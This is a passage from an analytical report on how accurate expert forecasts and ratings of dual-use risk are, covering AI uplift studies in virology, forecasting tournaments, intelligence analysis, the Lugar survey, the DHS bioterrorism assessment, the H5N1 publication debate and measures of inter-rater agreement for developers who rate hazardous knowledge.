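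The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The median rose to 1.5% if a model matched the best of several teams of virologists on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, the questions about failed experiments described earlier. In a different scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to complete a demanding piece of virology, the experts put the risk at 1.25%. They thought it would fall to 0.4% if developers protected their models and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

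In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study, the median respondent expected that no model would match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey and more than five years earlier than the median forecast.

This error matters because the experts had said the risk would be five times higher if a model passed the test, so their estimate should have risen to 1.5% once o3 did. Yet the forecasters Parry and colleagues questioned later in 2025, after the result was public, still gave a median of 0.3%. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions of a disaster, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. Perhaps the first group, when asked to imagine a model that good, assumed that much else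 had changed too. Still, a developer that had written "1.5% if this test is passed" into its plans would have been relying on a figure that a similar panel did not endorse after the test was passed.

### How much, and when

Experts expected too much of models in one survey and too little in the other, but the two surveys concern different things. The trial forecasts were about how much models of a given date help a person do physical work, and the virology test forecasts were about when a model would answer difficult questions well.

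A single trial can't fully separate the two kinds of error. Suppose mechanics predict that a repair chatbot will enable 27% of beginners to fix a rare washing machine, but only 5% succeed this year. If 27% succeed with next year's chatbot, the mechanics were right about the size of the effect but expected it a year too soon. If the figure stays at 5% no matter how good chatbots get, they were wrong about what text can do for a beginner. A developer would want to prepare in the first case and could relax its restrictions in the second.

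One reason to think the forecasters misjudged the size of the effect is that models from the same period helped novices a great deal with work on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison. The laboratory trial used several of the same models and found no benefit, so the difference is probably due to the nature of the work rather than the age of the models. The on-screen estimate comes from small groups, with ten people doing the written and multiple-choice tasks and 47 doing the programming ones.

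Models working alone often scored higher than the novices who were using them. An expert who looked only at a model's answers would therefore have overestimated how much a novice gained from it, even on tasks done on a screen.

There is also evidence that timing played a part. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the laboratory trial's records for one task, in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before doing the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 participants with access to models who requested materials as having asked for the right ones. But many had asked for several things at once, including the right ones. Their notebooks showed that only 33 used the right materials in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used the right method.

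Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of 56 or 41% of 29. The lower figure makes the practical work look like a formidable barrier. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice about the choice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. They expect future trials to find more uplift.

The 41% is probably an upper estimate of what the others could have done, because people who choose correctly may also be more careful in practical work. Rodriguez and colleagues concede that those who chose wrongly might have failed at the practical stage anyway. But better models can correct bad advice, so at least some of the forecasters' error may have been about timing.

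After seeing the trial's result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of people with models would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the answers for 2026 ranged from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. That is a very narrow range for people who had just been wrong by a factor of five. The work of Rodriguez and colleagues, which appeared after the second survey, is a reason to think it was too narrow.

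Later studies of planning have not settled the question. In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues found no confirmed material uplift in biology, but that finding depends on experts' grades. Chan and colleagues reviewed the field in September 2026 and called the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed, which seems fair.

### Scored forecasts on other questions

The largest comparison of experts and superforecasters on threats of this kind is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts answered forecasting questions about AI, nuclear war, climate change and disease, and tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the scores for the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known.

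On questions in the experts' own fields, the experts and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than two very simple rules, predicting no change and extending the existing trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. A person who always answers "it won't happen" will usually have a good forecasting record on weapons, so a good record alone does not show skill.

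Expecting little change was a poor rule for predicting progress in AI. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, the probabilities were 2.3% and 8.6%. The superforecasters, who were the most accurate group on the laboratory trial, were therefore the least accurate on how fast models would improve. A general tendency to give low estimates would produce both results. If that is the explanation, superforecasters are a good choice for judging whether today's model helps beginners but a poor one for judging how soon a better model will arrive.

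The tournament provides less evidence about biologists' accuracy. The institute did not publish a separate score for biology, and Williams, who described the 14 biological questions with the institute, counted only 14 experts on biological risk, eight of them graduate students. Some had joined through organisations concerned with human extinction, so they were probably more worried than the field as a whole.

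Seven of these experts completed the final survey, and their median probability of human extinction from disease by 2100 was 1.01%. The superforecasters' median was 0.012%, about 80 times lower. Nobody can score these forecasts now. The questions that can be scored don't show which group is more accurate about long-term risk, because participants who did well on them were no more likely to hold one view of that risk than another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views, on biology or anything else.

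COVID-19 was a harder test for biologists and epidemiologists, because a forecast of "no change" would have been wrong. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public for four predictions about the pandemic's effects by the end of that year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). For each prediction, people also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. If they were well calibrated, about three of their four ranges would contain it. The experts averaged 1.8, which means they were overconfident. They also substantially underestimated the pandemic, though they did better than the public, including those who were best with numbers.

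Experts have erred in both directions. They overestimated what novices would achieve in the laboratory, and underestimated both the pandemic and the speed of progress in AI. Lowering every rating by a fixed amount because of the laboratory trial would therefore make any underestimates worse. Overconfidence is the more consistent fault, and it is a reason to ask experts for ranges and to treat those ranges as too narrow.

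Combining experts' forecasts helps with some of these problems. McAndrew and Reich, in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States* (2022), ran 13 surveys of disease modellers between February and May 2020 and averaged their probabilities with equal weights rather than the Classical Model's performance weights. The average was rarely the best forecast on any one question, but it was more consistently accurate than any individual. The median forecast in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was also much more accurate than a typical participant's. Pooling did not correct the forecasts of the laboratory trial, because most people had erred in the same direction. The median of all 77 was still five times too high for the group with models.

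## How accurate are experts in security?

Political forecasters have an advantage over people who rate uplift because they soon find out whether they were right. Once an election has taken place or a ceasefire has held or collapsed, anyone who kept the forecasts can score them. Attacks with weapons of mass destruction are rare, so experts who forecast them have few outcomes to be scored against. Cyberattacks are common, but victims often keep the details to themselves.

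### Political experts and intelligence analysts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 political experts and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts did better than undergraduates, but even the best did much worse than the more sophisticated statistical models he tested. They were also overconfident, and experience made no difference to their accuracy.

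Canadian intelligence analysts did far better. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts of the Middle East and Africa wrote for their government between March 2005 and December 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts gave each forecast a number from 0 to 10, where 9 meant a 90% chance. Two specialists from outside the analysts' division later judged whether each event had happened. In 94% of cases, the analyst had either put the chance above 50% and the event happened, or put it below 50% and the event didn't happen.

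Mandel and Barnes also calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). It has three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always giving the events' overall frequency as the probability. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separated the events that happened from those that didn't. Dividing discrimination (0.182) by uncertainty (0.240) shows that the forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best of Tetlock's forecasters.

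The calibration error came mainly from underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes cut the typical error from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points by changing the analysts' 75% forecasts to 90% and their 90% forecasts to 100%, with matching changes below 50%. However, they chose and tested the correction on the same forecasts, so it would probably do less well on new ones. It also turns 10% into 0%, which would be reckless when forecasting a disaster.

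Tetlock and Mellers (2014) welcomed the study in *Judging political judgment* but worried about "apple-orange comparisons" with the earlier work. The two groups did face very different conditions.

| | Tetlock's experts | Canadian analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the questions | The researcher | The analysts, as they wrote their reports |
| How far ahead | Often several years | Up to about a year |
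| Who held them to account | Nobody, since their answers were anonymous | Managers, colleagues and officials |
| Usual fault | Overconfidence | Underconfidence |
| Effect of experience | None | Senior analysts discriminated better |

Choosing their own questions helps analysts' accuracy because they can avoid whatever seems impossible to predict. Many of their forecasts may also have predicted little change, as both examples printed by Mandel and Barnes do. One says that neither of two countries is likely to start a war within six months, and the other says that distrust will almost certainly keep two parties from forming a stronger alliance. Predicting no change was hard to beat in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but Mandel and Barnes do not report how it would have scored on the analysts' questions.

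A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 of them. These were again very accurate, and the study found no evidence that this was mainly because the topics were easy. Easy questions are therefore a less likely explanation, but they remain possible because a forecaster can be asked about a difficult topic on which nothing changes.

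Mandel and Barnes suspect that accountability mattered. Analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers, and colleagues often contributed, so each forecast partly reflected the organisation's judgement. Underconfidence was greatest on difficult and important questions, where a mistake would have been most embarrassing. Analysts got their feedback mostly from this review before publication, not from accuracy scores afterwards. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) notes that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy.

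The questions, the review and the accountability all differed, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* gives some separate evidence from a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. Forecasters tended to be more accurate if they were trained in probability, worked in teams that discussed their reasons, knew more about politics or were more open-minded. Individuals' skill was surprisingly consistent over the tournament's two years.

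About a fifth of the Canadian forecasts with numbers were worded too vaguely to tell clearly whether they had come true. Mandel and Barnes left these out, but when they gave them partial scores, the Brier score rose only to 0.090, so the good result doesn't depend on leaving them out.

Other reports use words such as "likely" instead of numbers, so *A comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) had people read the analysts' phrases and assign probabilities to them. A prediction market, in which participants trade on what will happen, was more accurate than the reports. But some of the error attributed to the analysts may have come from how readers interpreted their words.

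### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005, US Senator Richard Lugar sent a survey on weapons of mass destruction to 132 experts, of whom 85 replied. Lugar (2005) stressed in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* that the survey was "not meant to be a scientific poll", but people continued to cite its figures long afterwards.

| Event in the next ten years | Average | Median |
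|---|---|---|
| An attack involving a nuclear explosion, somewhere in the world | 29.2% | 20% |
| A major biological terrorist attack with numerous fatalities | 32.6% | 20% |
| A major chemical weapons terrorist attack with numerous fatalities | 30.5% | 15% |
| A terrorist attack with a radiological "dirty bomb" that affects a major portion of a city | 39.8% | 40% |

Only the nuclear question contains the words "somewhere in the world", and only that question includes attacks by governments. Lugar's summary treats all four risks as worldwide, but an American expert could easily have answered the other three with the United States in mind. A 2005 paper, quoted in an appendix to Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024), presents all four averages, even the nuclear one, as risks to the United States.

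Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, write that none of these attacks has happened since 2005. This is clear for the nuclear and radiological questions, but less clear for the chemical question because it doesn't define "major", "numerous" or "terrorist". In 2007, insurgents in Iraq added toxic gas to vehicle bombs, though the explosions caused most of the deaths. In 2013, a chemical attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, but the United States and other governments blamed Syrian government forces. Booker and colleagues' answer is the natural reading, but someone who counted either case would score the experts differently.

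Even if none of the attacks happened, this says little about calibration. An expert who gives a nuclear attack a 29.2% chance is also giving a 70.8% chance that there won't be one. If all four averages were exactly right and the risks were independent, the chance of a decade without any of the attacks would be

0.708 × 0.674 × 0.695 × 0.602 = 0.20.

Lugar points out that the risks aren't independent. If the attacks tend to happen together, the chance of a decade with no attacks rises to as much as 60%.

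A sceptic who had given each attack a 1% chance would have put the chance of a decade with no attacks at about 96%, again assuming independence. The outcome was therefore nearly five times as likely under the sceptic's forecast as under the experts', which is some evidence for the sceptic but not conclusive. Having 85 respondents doesn't make the evidence stronger, because they all forecast the same four events. The outcome proves wrong only those who answered 100%, as four did for a nuclear attack.

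Booker and colleagues are harsher and call the experts' predictive ability poor. They calculate that if the five-year averages from the same survey had held for three consecutive periods, the chance of no attack would have been between 44% and 61% for each type of weapon, which they compare to a coin flip. But an outcome that a forecast gave about a 50% chance is not evidence against that forecast. The experts also never said the risk would stay the same after the first five years. When Booker and colleagues combine the experts' answers with the absence of attacks in an illustrative calculation, the average ten-year estimate for a nuclear attack falls only from 29.2% to 23.2%.

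The survey has other problems that don't depend on what happened later. About 12% of the probability answers fell between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in each of the neighbouring bands. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they don't know, and such answers raise the average when most others are lower. The experts also disagreed widely, with answers to the nuclear question ranging from 0 to 100%. Booker and colleagues estimate that the type of weapon and the time frame together explained only 8% of the variation. The survey didn't ask for reasons, so nobody can tell what explained the rest.

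One of the published medians is probably wrong as well. The survey gives a median of 15% for a chemical attack within ten years, the same as for five years. But Booker and colleagues counted the answers on the printed chart and found that only 35 of the 80 were below 20%, so the ten-year median must have been at least 20%.

The choice of experts may have pushed the figures up. Lugar, who had co-written the main American programme for securing former Soviet weapons, picked people whose opinions he valued. The journalist Carl Bialik argued soon afterwards that arms experts tend to overstate risk because a greater risk makes their expertise more valuable. This is plausible, but the survey offers no way to test it. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cite the survey and class only 14 of them as critical.

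### The bioterrorism risk assessment

In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents to help the government decide where to spend money on defence. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) explains that dozens of experts estimated the probabilities of the steps of an attack, including the terrorists' choice of target and agent. Analysts multiplied the probabilities along each possible sequence of steps and combined the results with computer estimates of the harm.

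Parnell and colleagues sat on the committee that reviewed the assessment for the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008). The committee mainly objected that experts had assigned probabilities to terrorists' decisions as they would to earthquakes, even though terrorists watch what defenders do and adapt. Similarly, if a consultant puts the chance that a burglar will try the back door at 70% and the owner then fits a strong lock there, the burglar may go to the window instead, and the estimate no longer holds. The committee wanted analysts to work out the attacker's choice from what the attacker wants and can see.

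In a review of the council's draft, DHS (2008) replied that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered terrorists' aims and how they make decisions. It also objected that the council's preferred models assume attackers know which option will do the most damage, which even the US government can't always predict. Both arguments have some force, but while an expert can take current defences into account, the resulting probability doesn't show how attackers would respond if those defences changed. The elicited probabilities were therefore a poor basis for comparing defences, which is how the government wanted to use them.

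Parnell and colleagues also make a weaker objection, that multiplying many small probabilities makes every threat look negligible and would have done so for the attacks of September 11, 2001. Any one detailed plan is unlikely, so a tiny probability for a single plan isn't in itself a mistake. The overall risk is the total across all plans.

The questions DHS asked the experts had more basic faults. Washburn (2008), in *Review of BTRA Modeling*, an appendix to the council's report, points out that DHS asked for an "input regarding known preferences of terrorists" for each agent. Experts may have interpreted this differently, with only some taking it to mean the probability that terrorists would choose the agent. A full set of answers would have required 896 interviews, so DHS asked for one number per agent and rescaled it to fit every part of the model. Formulas then adjusted the numbers for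 lethality and other factors. If an expert had already allowed for lethality, the formulas would have counted it twice.

DHS also published the risks only relative to one another, so readers could not tell whether the agent at the top of the list was a likely threat or just less unlikely than the rest. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation similarly complained that people could not tell from the department's process how worried to be about bioterrorism compared with other threats.

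The council advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. DHS answered that only one of the alleged mathematical errors was real and that it hadn't affected the results. It added that a simpler analysis, done in parallel, had confirmed 75% to 80% of the ranking. But two analyses from the same department can easily share mistakes, and there were no attacks against which either side could check the experts' probabilities.

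### Cybersecurity

Computer security offers more facts from which to make seed questions. In *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance* (2014), Hannes Holm, Teodor Sommestad and two colleagues used seed questions and Cooke's Classical Model to score the calibration of 271 participants across four surveys. They then looked for signs that could identify well-calibrated people when no seed questions are available.

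Neither experience nor self-rated expertise correlated significantly with calibration. Agreement with the rest of the group was a better predictor, with an average correlation of 0.41. That is useful, but agreement accounted for only about 17% of the variation in calibration. Relying on agreement also gives no protection against a shared mistake like the one most forecasters of the laboratory trial made.

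Security specialists also produce huge numbers of ratings. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. The rater answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker needs physical access to the machine, and a formula turns the answers into a score. This method is meant to lead different raters to the same score.

Security experts often disagree with each other, and with their own earlier ratings, about how severe a flaw is. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder et al., 2024) surveyed 196 users of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and found that they answered some of its questions inconsistently even for very common types of flaw. When 59 of them rated the same flaws again in a later survey, 68% gave different severity ratings.

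A single answer can change a flaw's severity label. Under version 3.1 of the system, a flaw that scores 9.8 when an attacker can exploit it without anyone's help scores 8.8 if the victim first has to do something, such as open a file. That changes the label from "critical" to "high", and a company that repairs critical flaws first may leave this one for later. Two raters could easily disagree about whether the victim's action is necessary.

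CVSS measures how severe a flaw is, not how likely anyone is to exploit it, so even perfectly consistent scores would not predict attacks. FIRST, the association that maintains CVSS, also runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a statistical model that estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Users can compare those probabilities with observed attacks a month later.

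### What carries over to ratings of knowledge

The Canadian analysts did well at estimating probabilities, not at giving scores such as 7 out of 10 for usefulness, which they weren't tested on. Mandel and Barnes also left out conditional forecasts ("if X happens, Y is likely"), which made up 15% of the judgements in the reports. A rating of uplift is always conditional, because it estimates what would happen if a particular person had a particular document. The accuracy of intelligence analysts is therefore some reason to trust a security expert's forecast of what a government will do next year, but much less reason to trust the same expert's rating of how far a manual would help a beginner.

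A developer also cannot assume that correcting for underconfidence, by making forecasts more extreme, would improve its own experts' forecasts. Mandel and Barnes advise other intelligence organisations to study their own record before doing this. The same correction could have worsened some forecasts by the biologists and superforecasters who overestimated the novices. Experience is also an uncertain guide to accuracy, because it was associated with better forecasts in Canada but not among Tetlock's experts or Holm and Sommestad's participants.

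The lessons about wording apply more directly because they don't depend on the subject. If a question doesn't state the place, attacker or level of harm, an expert rating a document can assume the wrong one, just as Lugar's respondents could. Fixed categories help, but the CVSS results suggest they aren't enough to make ratings consistent.

The council's objection about adaptable attackers applies only in part. Whether a document would help someone already attempting a task is a question about ability and doesn't depend on which target that person would choose. But people who can't get one document will look for another.

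## What can be done when experts disagree?

Two mechanics may rate the danger of the same page of a repair manual 3 and 8 for several reasons. One may have rated the page alone and the other the whole manual. One may know that a wire in that machine stays live when the switch is off, and the other may not. They may picture different readers, such as a careful hobbyist and a landlord in a hurry. Or they may both expect one reader in 1,000 to get a shock but disagree about whether that is acceptable.

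Experts who rate knowledge for its use in weapons can disagree because someone misread the question, because they believe different facts, because they have different attackers in mind, or because they accept different levels of risk. Discussion should clear up a misread question within minutes. It can settle a dispute over facts if somebody has the evidence, but for weapons the evidence is often missing. Organisers can name an attacker on the form so that the experts all answer the same question, but this doesn't tell the developer which attacker to expect. Discussion can't settle how much risk is acceptable, because two people can know all the same things and still differ. That choice belongs to the developer or to a government, and an expert who builds their own view of acceptable risk into a score has partly made the choice for them.

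*Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* proposes remedies that depend on why experts disagree. Better deliberation could reduce differences in knowledge, for example by using review forms that list considerations that proved crucial in past reviews. Differences in risk tolerance call for a common standard. Making precautions less burdensome would not resolve the disagreement, but it would make it easier to err on the side of caution.

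It can be hard to tell which kind of disagreement a panel has. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists used the same scoring guide but agreed poorly, and they agreed least on suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could do the most harm. Some scored consistently higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each described a coherent approach. One gave priority to safety, another to keeping the person engaged, and the third to culture. A study of three people can't show how common such splits are, but it does show that training and a shared scoring guide may not remove them.

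An expert's general outlook can also affect their answers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares forecasts of a catastrophe that seemed to have nothing to do with AI. The third of forecasters who were most worried about AI put the chance of this catastrophe by 2100 at 0.14%, while the least worried third put it at 0.01%. The paper concludes that specialists are probably too pessimistic, because their work doesn't necessarily correct their pessimism. But the pattern alone doesn't establish this, since it would look the same if the less pessimistic group were too optimistic.

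### A survey that left experts far apart

By 2015, the US government had stopped funding some influenza research until it could weigh the risks and benefits. In *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) argued that this first requires estimating how likely bioweapons are to threaten the country and how far legitimate research is at risk of misuse. They asked 59 experts about the threat in a two-round Delphi survey. The experts still disagreed widely after the second round.

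Biological scientists often gave lower likelihoods than the other experts, and people over 50 gave higher ones. Biologists may know better how hard the work is, or they may be reluctant to see their own field as a threat. Older experts may remember the weapons programmes of the Cold War. The survey can't show which explanation is right, or which group was more accurate. Biologists don't always give the more reassuring answer. Virologists expected more novices to succeed in the laboratory trial than anyone else did. An attack also requires somebody who wants to carry it out, and biologists have no special knowledge of that.

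If professions differ this much, a panel's average depends on who is invited. Suppose biologists typically put the chance of some event at 10% and security specialists put it at 40%. A panel of eight biologists and two security specialists would average 16%, while a panel of two biologists and eight security specialists would average 34%.

The forecasters whose estimates moved closer together after the laboratory trial had a new result to consider, whereas experts in a second Delphi round see only each other's opinions and reasons.

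The same team later ran a modified Delphi on laboratory research for biological defence. Watson, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Expert Views on Biological Threat Characterization for the U.S. Government*, found support for the research and for continued oversight, but concluded that experts still needed to discuss what would count as a "red line", meaning research that nobody should do. A developer's cut-off is a line of this kind, and experts who agree that one should exist may still disagree about where it belongs.

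### The H5N1 papers

The decision whether to publish two papers on H5N1 bird flu is the closest public parallel to a developer's decision about a single document. In late 2011, *Science* was reviewing a manuscript from Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and *Nature* was reviewing one from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin. US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. The board had no legal power over publication, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes.

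In December 2011, the board unanimously advised the journals against publishing either paper in full. The journals could publish the general findings without the details others would need to repeat the work. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the main reason was that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the security risk.

Experts disagreed even about how deadly H5N1 influenza was. Of 577 people with confirmed infections, 340 had died, or 59%. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* describes how the virologist Peter Palese called this rate too high because nobody was counting people with no symptoms. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, and a colleague replied that the available blood surveys supported rates between 30% and 80%. Better data could have settled this argument, but the board had to give its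 advice without them.

A World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February 2012 came to the opposite conclusion. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. The two lead scientists presented unpublished data and then revised their manuscripts, and the board met again on March 29 and 30.

| | Kawaoka's paper | Fouchier's paper |
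|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | Leave out key details (unanimous) | Leave out key details (unanimous) |
| March 2012, revised versions | Publish in full (unanimous) | Publish the data, methods and conclusions after clarifications (12 to 6) |

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought the revised papers did not contain information that would allow near-term misuse. They expected the findings to help health officials monitor the virus, and they feared that withholding them would damage the international cooperation that pandemic preparation depends on. The minority called the data in Fouchier's paper "immediately and directly enabling". They thought the benefits would probably not arrive soon, partly because existing monitoring systems were poorly equipped to use the findings.

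Both sides agreed that cooperation mattered and that the government needed better rules. They disagreed mainly about uplift, meaning what somebody could do with the paper. Eighteen selected experts read the same manuscript, questioned its author and talked for two days, and still split two to one.

The revised papers and the new data explain part of the change since December. The board had also received a classified security briefing and unpublished information about the virus in nature. But its options had changed too. The December advice assumed that somebody could send the missing details to the researchers and officials who needed them. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) reports that experts at the Geneva meeting had concluded that nobody could set up a system for this quickly. Ken Berns, a board member, said afterwards that they "found out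 they couldn't make redaction work". A member could therefore have changed their vote while still thinking the paper as dangerous as in December, so the votes don't measure only how dangerous members thought it was.

Osterholm, who voted with the minority on Fouchier's paper, objected to how the meeting was run. His leaked letter said that officials had chosen an agenda and speakers that gave a "one-sided" picture, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), which was published by the centre he directed. He complained that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research, so the board's advice would affect them. He also called the security briefing useless, partly because it ignored irresponsible scientists who might repeat the work without proper precautions. Members who considered only terrorists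 were therefore assessing a different risk from the one that worried him.

Amy Patterson of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had organised the meeting, rejected the charge. In CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she points out that the board's task was to judge the revised papers, not to reconsider the old ones. She says that Osterholm had received the draft agenda a week earlier and NIH found no comments from him, and that many members had told her the briefing was thorough and helpful. Her reply answers much of the complaint about procedure but is less convincing on conflicts of interest, because it relies on the board's expertise and impartiality and doesn't show that the invited speakers were disinterested.

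The earlier, unanimous advice, given in December, also had a gap, because the people who agreed on it lacked one relevant kind of expertise. Kathleen Vogel writes in a policy brief for International Security that the intelligence analysts responsible for such threats did not see the manuscripts or the board's deliberations until after the first recommendations.

In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012), Collins accepted the March advice on behalf of NIH. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. In *H5N1* (2014), Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had also voted against Fouchier's paper, compared the debate to the parable of the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant and quarrel about the whole. She added that there was still no consensus on how to oversee such research.

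### Measuring disagreement

A vote of 12 to 6 is easy to describe, but a developer with thousands of rated documents needs a summary of how often raters agree. The simplest is the percentage of items on which two raters agree, but this can be misleading because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two mechanics each mark 90 of 100 pages as harmless. If they chose the pages at random, they would still agree on about 82. If they agree on 86, their judgement has added only about 4 pages of agreement.

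Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of inter-rater agreement, corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The mechanics disagree on 14% of pages and would disagree on 18% by chance, so their alpha is about 1 − 14/18, or 0.2. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative alpha means less agreement than chance. Alpha works with more than two raters and with missing answers. On an ordered scale, it can also treat ratings of 1 and 4 as a bigger disagreement than ratings of 2 and 3.

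Other statistics estimate chance agreement differently, which can greatly change the result. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether 908 comments in reviews of scientific papers were correct, and they agreed on 85.8%. Cohen's kappa, which is similar to alpha, was only 0.28. Most of the comments were correct, and the published figures imply that two people would have agreed on about 80% by chance. Gwet's AC1, which puts chance agreement much lower in such cases, was 0.82. On one common scale, this kappa indicates "fair" agreement, while the AC1 indicates "almost perfect" agreement. A claim that experts agreed well is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the statistic and the share of items in each category.

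Few published studies report how closely experts agree when they rate dual-use knowledge, and there seems to be none for biology that a developer could use as a benchmark. The clearest example is *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), a computer security study in which three security experts rated 430 tasks on a four-point scale. Each task required a model to demonstrate a software flaw, and the experts judged how little further work it would take to turn a correct demonstration into misuse. Alpha was 0.615 (95% interval 0.560 to 0.665), and pairs of experts gave the same score 52.5% of the time.

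*Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (2026) gives 0.67 as the level researchers commonly consider acceptable, so the security experts fell slightly short. In that study, three experts read 24 papers and agreed closely on which research designs the papers used, but less closely on how credibly the papers applied them. Rating uplift is more like judging credibility. Agreement was far lower still among the psychiatrists and among the three reviewers in *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)*, who rated the strength of pandemic policy studies.

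| What three raters judged | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Which research designs a paper uses | 0.92 |
| How credibly a paper applies them | 0.75 |
| How close a software demonstration comes to misuse | 0.615 |
| Overall strength of a study of COVID-19 policy, before discussion | 0.16 |
| Mental-health answers, on the factor with the worst agreement | -0.203 |

These figures are only roughly comparable, because alpha also depends on the scale and on how varied the items are.

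For a developer that uses a cut-off, expert disagreement matters most when it is about which side an item falls on. Saebo and colleagues drew their main cut-off between 2 and 3, and 82.4% of pairs of ratings fell on the same side. The experts split on a larger share of tasks than the remaining 17.6% suggests, because when three experts split two to one, one of the three pairs still agrees. The published counts imply that the experts were divided over at least 110 of the 430 tasks, or about a quarter.

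Breaking a judgement into parts can raise agreement. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people rated threats to a payment system for AI agents. They answered 21 narrower questions about each threat, and a formula turned the answers into a severity band. This band matched the one from an earlier rater's answers in 111 of 120 cases. However, broad bands hide small differences, and the match shows only that the eight people's answers usually led to the same band as one other person's.

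*K-Alpha Calculator* treats high agreement as evidence that a rating scheme is clear and the raters are well trained, but such raters can still agree on a wrong rating.

### Six ways to handle a split

Once the experts have answered, the organisers can handle the remaining disagreement in several ways.

| Approach | Information lost | Error that becomes likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Report the whole spread | None of the scores, though reasons may be missing | The decision-maker picks whichever score suits them |
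| Run another round | The first, independent answers, unless the organisers keep them | The group agrees on a wrong answer |
| Look for the questions that divide the camps | Concerns that nobody can test soon | The decision comes late, or rests on whatever was easiest to test |
| Require consensus | The contested items | The rating set contains mostly easy cases |
| Trim outliers | The views of a small minority | A danger that only one expert noticed gets through |
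| Act on the cautious tail | How many experts saw no danger | The developer restricts harmless knowledge |

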